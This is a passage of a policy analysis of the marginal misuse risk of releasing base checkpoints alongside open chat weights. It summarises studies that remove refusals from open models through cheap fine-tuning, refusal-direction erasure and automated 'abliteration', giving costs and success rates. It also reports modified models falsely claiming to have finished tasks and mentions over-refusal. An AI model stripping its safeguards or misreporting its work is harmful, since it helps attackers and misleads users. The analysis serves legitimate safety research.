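# Does releasing a base checkpoint add risk when the chat version's weights are already open?

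## Base checkpoints, chat checkpoints and marginal risk

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text and code. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some harmful requests. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Developers save the base checkpoint at the end of pretraining and the chat checkpoint, which many call "instruction-tuned," at the end of post-training.

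Some companies that openly release a model's chat weights also release its base weights. Some people think this adds almost no risk, because anyone with the chat weights can already remove the refusals cheaply. Others worry that a base checkpoint has no refusals to remove, so an attacker may need less skill to misuse it, and that it gets less testing before release.

### What each phase leaves in the weights

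*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training process for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The 32-billion-parameter model trained first on about 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly web text and other crawled material. It then went through "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens weighted toward math, code and question answering, followed by a short stage on long documents. These stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, and post-training took about nine days. Post-training started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, followed by preference tuning, in which it learns to favor the better of two answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Safety training, which teaches refusals, is part of post-training.

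Post-training used to be a smaller part of training. OpenAI said in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that it used under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and described it as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. Nine days out of 56 is a much larger share, although the Olmo team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings. The Chinese developer DeepSeek goes further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it pretrained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens, trained separate specialists for areas such as math, coding and agent work, and then trained a single model to match them all. A chat checkpoint made this way can be much more capable than its base.

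Base checkpoints have changed too. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later training, and DeepSeek added data from agent tasks at the same stage. So a recent base checkpoint has already been trained on plenty of material that resembles an assistant's work, even though it hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fed models pairs of true and false statements, such as which country a city is in. They then copied internal states from one run into the other to see where the copy flipped the model's true-or-false output, which gives a rough map of where the model represents a fact. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the maps of the base and chat checkpoints correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The internal direction that separates true from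 false statements was also nearly the same in both. The direction associated with refusal was different, and the base model's version had little effect when transplanted into the chat model. The team also found that post-training creates some new representations. The study used small models and simple facts, so it leaves open whether longer chains of know-how survive post-training equally intact.

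Post-training does change how a model gets from stored information to an answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. On negated statements, a simple classifier using the internal states could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models gave poor answers, which post-training corrected. When the task was to tell human writing from AI writing, post-training made the answers worse on average. Sometimes a base model needs very little help to use the information it has. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can perform nearly as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning when researchers dictate only the first two tokens of its reply.

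Any dangerous knowledge a model has probably comes mostly from pretraining, so it is in both the base and chat checkpoints. Trained refusals are only in the chat checkpoint. The ability to turn that knowledge into usable answers is also mostly in the chat checkpoint, though an uncertain amount is already in the base.

### One question put to both

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, used the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, which had only been through pretraining, might move on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were text on a web page. InstructGPT, the post-trained version, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

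A person who wants an answer from a base checkpoint has to write text whose natural continuation is the answer. In an example from Hugging Face's lesson *Chat Templates*, a base model given "The weather today is" may add "sunny and warm." A chat checkpoint instead takes input in a fixed format that marks whose turn it is, and it replies to a question rather than continuing the text. The usual workaround for a base checkpoint is few-shot prompting, or putting a few worked examples before the real question. DeepSeek tested its own base checkpoints this way, and V4-Pro-Base scored 90.1% with five examples on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

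That is a strong score, but an exam with fixed answer choices suits this method unusually well. Open-ended help is harder to get this way. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prefix meant to make it follow instructions, its human raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers.

OpenAI also found in 2022 that a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful instructions better, so it wrote that such models would have to learn to refuse some of them. A base checkpoint has not been trained to refuse, but it also lacks much of the instruction training that made refusals necessary.

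### What happens when weights are public

A company that runs a model on its own servers can screen requests, filter outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do this when people download the weights and run the model themselves. In a 2024 report on open-weight models, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained that developers who publish weights cannot see or moderate what users do with them, and cannot take the weights back. A hosting site may delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls.

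A downloaded checkpoint keeps whatever training put into the weights, including refusals, but those refusals can be removed. NTIA noted that users can fine-tune the safeguards away and distribute the result, so public chat checkpoints tend to have uncensored derivatives, which are modified copies that no longer refuse.

A publicly released model is not necessarily usable. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the release of a component from access to it, which also depends on resources, ease of use and how useful the component is once it runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. NTIA observed that such models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where takedown requests have some effect. For base checkpoints, ease of use may matter more than hardware, since the base and chat versions of a model need about the same hardware to run.

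A developer that withholds the base checkpoint can still publish it later, but publication is irreversible, which matters for any release decision.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. The answer depends heavily on what counts as "already."

NTIA defined marginal risk as the additional risk from widely available weights compared with closed models or with other technologies. Under its test, a risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from search engines, smaller AI models and other existing tools. It also had to come from future releases, over and above the risk from weights that are already out.

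In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) similarly asked how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. They insisted on assessing each threat separately, and the results differed widely. For automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of the open models of early 2024 to be low, partly because attackers already had good tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let non-experts target a specific person. They also reviewed seven earlier misuse studies and found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

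When a chat version's weights are already public, the marginal risk of releasing the base checkpoint is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. The baseline is a world where the public already has the chat checkpoint, all its uncensored derivatives, and every other available model and tool. Closed models and web search are the wrong baseline because neither changes when the base checkpoint comes out. NTIA's condition about weights already released comes closest to the right one, and Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

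Under this framing, a base checkpoint could be quite dangerous and still add no risk if the chat weights already give attackers the same help for the same effort. It could also add risk without containing any new knowledge, if it lowers the minimum knowledge, time and equipment a person needs to get harmful help. A developer that has published neither checkpoint faces a different question, because it can still avoid the danger of releasing the chat weights.

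The method's proponents acknowledge some of its limits. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Kapoor and colleagues said that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot handle dangers nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow, since later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections. This applies fairly strongly to base checkpoints, which developers publish largely so that others can train them further.

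### Who publishes the base

Developers differ on whether they release base checkpoints alongside chat versions. DeepSeek posted preview versions of V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026 (The Next Web, *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*), and its Hugging Face page offers base and chat weights for both. Google released Gemma 4 the same month, and the model card (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 31B*) lists "pre-trained" and "instruction-tuned" variants. OpenAI announced two open-weight models in August 2025, both post-trained, with no base checkpoint alongside (*Introducing gpt-oss*).

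| Release | Base checkpoint public? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash (April 2026) | Yes, for both | DeepSeek |
| Gemma 4 (April 2026) | Yes | Google DeepMind |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Yes, plus a checkpoint from every post-training stage | Laubrock |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Yes, plus intermediate checkpoints | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | Yes | Laubrock |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | No | Ettinger and colleagues |
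| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | No | OpenAI |

The report's question applies most directly to the last two rows, because the chat weights are open and the developer can still decide whether to release the base. DeepSeek and Google have already released both, so for their models the only question is what difference the base has made.

### Two meanings of "base model"

The term "base model" can be ambiguous in research on this subject. People who fine-tune models often use it for the model they started from, which is frequently a chat checkpoint with its safety training intact. For example, *Chat Templates*, from the documentation of the fine-tuning company Predibase, lists Llama-2-7b-chat under a heading for "base models".

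Many papers on removing refusals use "base" in this sense. Their claims that an attack made a model more harmful than "the base model" usually rest on comparing a modified chat checkpoint with the original chat checkpoint. Such a comparison is evidence about refusal removal but not about how a true base checkpoint would have behaved, and a reader who misses this distinction could take it as proof that base checkpoints are safe.

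File names help distinguish base from chat checkpoints only if the reader knows the developer's naming convention. Google adds the suffix "-it" to the chat version, so "gemma-4-31B" is the base checkpoint. "DeepSeek-V4-Pro" is a chat checkpoint, because DeepSeek adds "-Base" to the base version instead.

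## The argument that a base release adds little, step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Refusals are the only protection in the chat weights.
2. Removing the refusals is cheap.
3. Removing them costs the model little ability.
4. The base checkpoint knows nothing dangerous that the chat checkpoint lacks.
5. So publishing the base checkpoint changes little, because anyone who wants harmful help can already get it from the chat weights.

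### What evidence bears on each premise

Whether refusals are the only protection depends on how the developer trained the model, so the relevant evidence is training records and tests of models with other protections. Developers can ship filters with open weights to screen inputs and outputs, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch them off. Durable safeguards, which are designed to survive changes to the weights, are harder to remove. One candidate is leaving dangerous text out of pretraining. Casper and colleagues describe mixed results. Some teams greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats this way, but one version of the method was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. Filtering pretraining text also protects the base checkpoint, which was not trained on that text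 either, but a base release could undo a safeguard added in post-training, because that safeguard protects only the chat checkpoint.

Removing a chat model's refusals can cost little, and people have already done it many times. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues say that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable safeguards.

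Researchers can check whether removing a chat model's refusals reduces its ability by testing it before and after, ideally on tasks that resemble real misuse. They should run the same tests on the base checkpoint, because a derivative that has lost some ability may still be much more useful than a base checkpoint that someone has to coax into answering.

Testing the premise about knowledge requires comparing the base and chat checkpoints directly. Du and colleagues found nearly identical maps of stored facts in base and chat models, which fits the premise. Casper and colleagues also cite evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. The premise is less certain if the developer tried to erase dangerous knowledge during post-training.

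Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because difficulty depends on the person. Spending $200 and an afternoon on training software is easy for a machine-learning student, but it may stop someone who has never used a command line. If that person found it easier to prompt a base checkpoint, the release would still matter. The conclusion also requires that nobody finds the base checkpoint easier to misuse than what is already available.

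### The cheapest-route rule

The argument can be made more carefully by comparing all the routes to the same harmful help. An attacker will take the easiest one, given the money, time, skill and equipment each requires. A base checkpoint therefore adds risk only if it gives someone an easier route than every existing one, or an ability that no other route gives.

Existing routes include downloading an uncensored derivative, removing the refusals oneself, and using a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse). Other models, search engines and textbooks count too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states the general principle that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. It also notes that most current evaluations don't systematically compare a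 model with those alternatives.

The part of the rule about new abilities matters most for attackers who want to train a model further. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argued that public weights let people add capabilities without paying for pretraining. But chat weights allow this too, so releasing the base adds risk here only if it is a noticeably better starting point.

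Developers are unusually well placed to apply the rule to their own base checkpoints. NTIA warned that evidence of a model's risks may appear only after its release. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that companies often lack the information to compare their own model with a rival's. These problems are smaller for a base release. The chat weights are already public, so anyone can measure how hard they are to misuse, and the developer can test the base privately before deciding whether to release it.

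### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 novices, 100 hobbyists and 10 specialists all want the same harmful help. Each novice will spend up to 2 hours getting it, each hobbyist 20 and each specialist 200. Getting it by prompting the base checkpoint takes 5 hours, and every route gives equally good help.

| Situation before the base release | Cheapest existing route | People who can already get help | People added if base prompting takes 5 hours | People added if it takes 1 hour |
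|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) An uncensored derivative is available | 1 hour | 1,110 | 0 | 0 |
| (B) No derivative exists, so people must remove refusals themselves | 15 hours | 110 | 0 | 1,000 |
| (C) Durable safeguards make removal slow | 150 hours | 10 | 100 | 1,100 |

When a derivative is available, everyone can spare the hour it takes, so the base release adds nobody. Without a derivative, novices can't spare the 15 hours needed to remove refusals, but they can't spare the 5 hours needed to prompt the base either. The release saves each hobbyist 10 hours without bringing in anyone new. If durable safeguards make removal take 150 hours, only the specialists can manage it, and the base release adds all 100 hobbyists.

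The results change a lot if prompting the base model takes only 1 hour. The release still adds nobody when a derivative is available, but it adds 1,000 novices when there isn't one and 1,100 people when the chat version has durable safeguards.

The outcome depends on the skill bar (the least knowledge, time and equipment a person needs to get harmful help) and on how durable the chat version's safeguards are. If prompting the base took more than 20 hours, the release would add nobody to the people who can get harmful help in any of the three situations. If it took 2 hours or less, the release would add the novices wherever there is no derivative. If it took between 2 and 20 hours, the release would make a difference only when the safeguards are durable.

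The calculation for durable safeguards assumes that only the chat checkpoint has them. If the developer had kept the dangerous material out of pretraining, prompting the base model for 5 hours wouldn't produce it.

Once someone publishes a good derivative of a model that had none, the base release no longer matters for anyone who can find and run that derivative. Publication is hard to reverse, so the added risk of a base release may be highest just after the chat version comes out.

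### What the example leaves out

Real attackers don't have fixed time budgets. Chan and colleagues placed potential attackers along a curve by how much each would gain from an attack after costs. Lower costs shift the whole curve, which makes an attack worthwhile for some people who wouldn't have bothered before. On this model, saving each hobbyist 10 hours could increase misuse, even though that saving counts as zero in the table. Chan and colleagues acknowledged that cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders, such as states that monitor or deter attackers, but argued that attackers' costs would still fall on balance.

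The example also assumes that everyone knows about the cheapest route and can use it. Williams and colleagues studied a similar assumption in the safety policies of AI companies, some of which allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They listed three conditions that would have to hold for this not to increase misuse:

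- Attackers know about the riskier model.
- Attackers can switch to it easily.
- Attackers gain nothing from using both models together.

They considered the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

These conditions seem more likely to hold for a base checkpoint and an uncensored derivative of the same model. A novice who has never heard of uncensored derivatives probably hasn't heard of base checkpoints either. Switching is easy because both need about the same hardware. Using both might still help an attacker, but the two contain mostly the same information, so the benefit is probably smaller than with two independently trained models.

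Cheaper fine-tuning makes open chat weights easier to misuse, which raises the total risk but lowers the marginal risk of releasing the base checkpoint too. Chan and colleagues described several ways researchers were reducing the cost of fine-tuning, including a method that cut the number of values to train in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000.

### Who has argued this about base checkpoints

Few people seem to have argued in print that a base checkpoint adds little risk once the chat weights are public, though many have argued about the marginal risk of open models in general.

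The most direct exchange is in the comments on *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, which objected that anyone could remove the safety measures from Meta's open models. One commenter called this framing misleading because Meta also released base models, which had no safety measures to remove. The protest's organizer replied that they hadn't known about the base release and would mention it in future. Another commenter thought the tuned models were "arguably the most dangerous" because people can more easily guide them toward specific objectives. This is close to the argument that the base adds little, but the commenter was criticizing Meta for releasing the tuned models, not defending the base release.

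Microsoft has been more cautious. In *Base model*, a discussion thread on Hugging Face, mrfakename asked whether Microsoft would release the base version of its open Phi-4 model. Someone from Microsoft answered that safety guidelines made this difficult because a model without post-training "can say unwanted things." That answer concerns the base checkpoint's own behavior, not whether an attacker would gain anything beyond what the published Phi-4 weights already offered.

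Withholding the base may also achieve less than it seems to. Within two weeks of OpenAI releasing gpt-oss-20b, the researcher Jack Morris published a modified version that behaved more like a base model, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*. The modification doesn't recover the original base checkpoint, but it may be enough for people who mainly want freer text continuation.

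### Small increments can add up

Even if each release adds little risk, many releases could add a lot. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, calls this "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. *Marginal risk is BS*, a LessWrong post, makes the same objection. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. A developer can also get a large increase past a test of marginal risk by splitting it into smaller steps. The post suggests that a limit on the rate of increase would make more sense, though its author hadn't seen anyone propose one.

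A commenter replied that risks don't simply add up. In their example, each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligence and a 10% chance of making it safe enough, and the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The third adds less than three percentage points because most of the risk came from the first developer. The author agreed that the original calculation was too simple, but noted that it is more accurate when the risks are small.

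Base releases often resemble the commenter's case. If good uncensored derivatives are already available, each base release adds nobody, no matter how many there are. The objection is stronger when each release makes misuse slightly easier than before. Suppose that in the worked example, a series of base checkpoints shortens the fastest route from 15 hours to 2, one hour at a time. The first twelve releases add nobody, and the thirteenth adds all 1,000 novices. If the novices' time limits varied more, each release would add a few people, and no single release would look alarming.

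A small percentage increase can also mean a lot of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody released such models openly and closed models had good safeguards. If base releases added 1% to that figure, they would cause about 1,000 deaths a year. The 1% is only an illustration, and Greenblatt's estimate is very uncertain. Greenblatt also thought that, at this level of capability, open weights probably reduce larger risks from AI by enough to outweigh the deaths.

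### A baseline of existing models rises by itself

A related objection is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a "pre-AI" baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, for instance by using the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could then grow exponentially, and calls judging open releases against earlier ones a "slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most mature safety-critical industries instead use a stable baseline to judge whether a system's risk is acceptable.

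OpenAI made such a comparison for gpt-oss. In the *gpt-oss model card*, it considered whether the larger model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, and concluded that it wouldn't. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model adversarially to see how dangerous it could become, and on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to matching it without such tuning. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticized this approach for relying on "a moving target" without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, and those models became part of the baseline for later releases.

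*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar loophole in Meta's policy. Meta measured how much a model helps attackers relative to existing resources, including other AI models, so it could release a dangerous model if an equally dangerous one was already available. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

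A fixed baseline avoids this, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it could handicap developers whose competitors use weaker safeguards, and that it ignores real changes in the threats people face. Some developers combine the two approaches. According to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model, but allowed itself to reconsider the required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

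For a base release, the developer has usually raised the baseline by publishing the chat weights, so the order of release matters. In the worked example with no derivative and no other route to the same help, if prompting the base takes 5 hours, whichever checkpoint comes out first adds 110 people and the other adds nobody. If prompting the base takes 1 hour, releasing the chat version first adds 110 people, and releasing the base afterwards adds another 1,000. In the reverse order, the base adds all 1,110 and the chat version adds nobody. A developer planning to release both could therefore make one of them look harmless by releasing it second.

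Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in liability law. Suppose a worker gets cancer after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own negligence made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. A developer that hasn't released either checkpoint should likewise assess the combined risk of releasing both, compared with releasing neither.

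Once the chat weights are out, a developer can only decide whether to add to the risk. Measuring risk against an older baseline might show that the chat release was a mistake, but it wouldn't make withholding the base checkpoint more effective. The rising-baseline objection is therefore mainly a reason to be more careful about releasing chat weights.

### Does the argument also make safety training pointless?

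One possible objection to the argument about base checkpoints is that if refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might as well not train them into an open model. Nobody seems to have made exactly this objection, but some writers have come close. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, asked whether anyone seriously believed that safety work on an open model would survive "two days of the internet working to remove it." *Llama we doing this again*, a LessWrong post about Llama 2, suggested that overly strict safety measures could make open models less safe overall, because false refusals drive ordinary users to alternatives.

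One reply is that safety training also protects people who aren't trying to misuse a model. Williams and colleagues point to harms such as bad health advice and encouragement of suicide, which are likely to grow with the number of people exposed to a poorly protected model. But most of these people will never remove a model's refusals and are unlikely to talk to a base checkpoint, so developers can value this protection and still think a base release adds little.

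Another reply is that imperfect safeguards can still reduce misuse. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. Greenblatt guessed that filtering out dangerous virology data, or robustly removing the related capabilities after training, might cut the bioweapons risk from open models by a factor of two or three, even though a terrorist could still train the model on that data. In the worked example, ordinary refusals stop 1,000 novices as long as nobody has published a derivative.

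But this second reply makes the risk from the base checkpoint harder to dismiss. If refusals are valuable because they stop novices, a version without refusals could be dangerous if novices can use it. A developer who trains refusals for this reason can consistently release the base only if it is too difficult for novices to prompt or they can already get the same help more easily elsewhere.

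## Experiments on what can be made from chat weights alone

The argument that a base release adds little risk assumes that removing a chat model's refusals is cheap and that the model loses little ability in the process. Since 2023, researchers have tested both claims on models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. They typically send a model several hundred harmful requests before and after the change and count the refusals, then run ordinary tests of knowledge, math or coding to see what else changed.

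### The price of removal

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes fine-tuning that cost under $200, including renting one GPU and generating training examples. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%). Afterwards it refused five. It also complied with most requests involving copyright, a category absent from the training examples. Jailbreaking the original model worked less well, since on another benchmark the Llama 2 models still refused 35% to 55% of requests after a simple jailbreak.

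A year later, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) described a cheaper method that involves no training. In each of 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, one direction in the model's internal activity largely controlled whether it refused. Erasing that direction from the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model cost under $5 of computing. In Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a standard refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share judged safe by an automatic classifier from 97% to 15%.

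The second figure is higher because a model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. When the team asked an edited Gemma 7B for bomb-making instructions, the model suggested mixing the ingredients of a bath bomb (baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt).

Results also varied between model families. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 7B gave harmful answers 79% of the time, about as often as the original did under jailbreaks tailored to each request. The edited Llama 2 70B did so only 4% of the time with Meta's default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content. The rate was 63% without that prompt, which anyone running the weights can leave out.

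Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method made misuse slightly easier. They thought it did not substantially change the risk from open weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. The same marginal-risk reasoning applies to base checkpoints.

Since then, removing refusals has become largely automatic. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) used a public tool that searches for an effective edit on its own. "Abliteration" is a nickname for erasing the refusal direction. For chat models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, the median search on one high-end GPU took 18 minutes with methods based on refusal directions and 81 minutes with a newer method that adjusts the weights more broadly. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, those searches would cost about $1.20 and $5.40.

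### The skill it takes

For comparison, Arditi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Training took about 10 minutes on one GPU and eliminated refusals, but they noted that creating good examples took "non-trivial effort." That effort adds more to the skill required than the training does, because a novice can rent a GPU fairly easily but may struggle to collect a few hundred harmful answers and judge their quality.

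Later experiments needed fewer harmful examples. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed most refusals with 51. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, used none. They took 1,000 harmless questions and answers, altered the answers to disrupt a model's tendency to refuse, and fine-tuned 13 open models on them. They also tested three closed models using a larger set. Safety scores fell by about 50 percentage points on average. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b dropped from 99.6% to 43.5% on one benchmark and from 85.5% to 24.1% on another. The alteration caused most of the drop. On the first benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score only from 94.4% to 88.5%, while fine-tuning on the altered examples lowered it to 33.7%.

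This approach doesn't require an attacker to collect harmful answers, but it is weaker than the alternatives. Qwen2.5-32B still scored 66% on the first benchmark afterwards. Guo and colleagues also didn't try to preserve the models' general ability, so their experiment is good evidence that refusals are fragile but not that the modified models are useful.

Erasing the refusal direction requires no harmful answers either. With an automatic tool, a user mostly needs to be able to install software, rent a suitable GPU and notice when the result is bad. It is unclear how long this takes a beginner, because these experiments measured GPU time for experienced researchers. An 18-minute search could easily take someone new to it a weekend. Many beginners can avoid this work by downloading a derivative that someone else has made.

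### What the model loses

Early results suggested that models lose almost no capability when their refusals are removed. The 70-billion-parameter model that Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned scored 63% on the broad exam MMLU, against 62% for the original. For the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited, scores on most exams fell by less than one point on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on grade-school math. All 13 models also scored 1.0 to 5.9 points lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Some of its questions involve conspiracy theories and stereotypes, so a less cautious model may well answer them differently.

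Multiple-choice exams can miss damage from fine-tuning, though. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning hardly changed their models' multiple-choice scores, but an AI judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the original models' answers. The loss was smaller in larger models. Erasing the refusal direction caused no noticeable loss at any size they tested.

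Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared three methods on two small chat models: erasing the refusal direction, fine-tuning on harmful answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers. All three brought the models close to the top of a five-point harmfulness scale, but they differed a lot in how much ability they cost. The table gives average scores across five tests of science and common sense. (The paper calls the original chat models "base" models.)

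| Chat model | Original | Refusal direction erased | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 50.6 |

Fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's score by 18 points but did not lower the score of the much larger Llama 2 model from 2023. Size may explain part of the difference, since Dombrowski and colleagues also saw less damage in larger models. The training data and the amount of training probably matter too.

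Reinforcement learning preserved exam scores fairly well, but the resulting models claimed to have completed tasks they had no way of doing and made up information about things that don't exist. Further training reduced these false claims without bringing back the refusals. False claims are worst for novices, who are the least able to tell a real answer from an invented one.

The reinforcement-learning models could still recognize harmful requests when asked. When Kabir and Tiganj told them to reflect on safety before answering, the average harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and to 2.7 for Llama. They report that the instruction had little effect on the fine-tuned models, but the contrast is clear only for Qwen, because the fine-tuned Llama model's score fell about as far, from 4.9 to 2.5. An attacker has no reason to include such an instruction, though.

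Young measured ability in larger and more recent models, using five exams that covered knowledge, math, coding and following instructions. Across 42 edited models, changes in average score ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Nearly all the models also refused fewer harmless requests, which benefits ordinary users. A more thorough version of one edit cut Gemma 4's refusals by another 20 points, but it also lowered the model's average score by 21 points and its score on one coding test by 53.

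An attacker can choose how to remove a chat model's refusals, so the most relevant method is the effective one that damages the model's abilities least. That method usually lowers exam scores by a few points at most. The main uncertainty is whether these exams are good proxies for misuse, since a model could keep its score on school science while getting worse at guiding someone through a long and difficult project.

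### How much the refusals were holding back

Dombrowski and colleagues tried to measure dangerous ability more directly. They tested Llama-3 chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion, and multiplied two results for each:

effective dangerous ability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. Compliance is the share of open-ended dangerous requests that the model answers.

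On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals barely changed it. Compliance was usually below 5% in the original models but reached as much as 95% after refusals were removed. At 85% accuracy, raising compliance from 5% to 95% raises the score, which is accuracy times compliance, from 0.04 to 0.81.

The original models' scores stayed roughly flat as size increased, because larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. Without refusals, the scores rose with size. Refusals therefore lower scores more in larger models, and a larger model without them is more useful to an attacker. This applies to a derivative made from the chat weights, and may apply to a base checkpoint if people can get usable answers from it.

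The measure is crude. Random guessing scores 25% on the four-choice questions. The questions are also harmless, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could help someone build a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate would be too high if models answer dangerous requests less competently than test questions. They also studied only models with ordinary safety training, so the results don't show what would happen with durable safeguards.

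### Whether newer models resist better

If developers were making refusals harder to remove, the argument about base checkpoints would get weaker with each new generation of models. There was some reason to suspect this, because the developer of the tool Young used had reported that erasing the refusal direction usually worked on older models but often failed on the latest ones.

Young tested this on five pairs of chat models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer. Every model got the same search budget and the same limit on how far an edit could change its behavior on harmless prompts. Young then sent each edited model 972 harmful requests that the search had not used, and an automatic judge counted the refusals. Because the budget was fixed, a more resistant model would keep more of its refusals rather than need more searching. For each model, the table shows the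 results of whichever main method left the fewest refusals.

| Older and newer model | Refusals before editing | Refusals after the most effective edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% and 89.9% | 3.9% and 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 88.3% and 89.3% | 26.6% and 0.6% |
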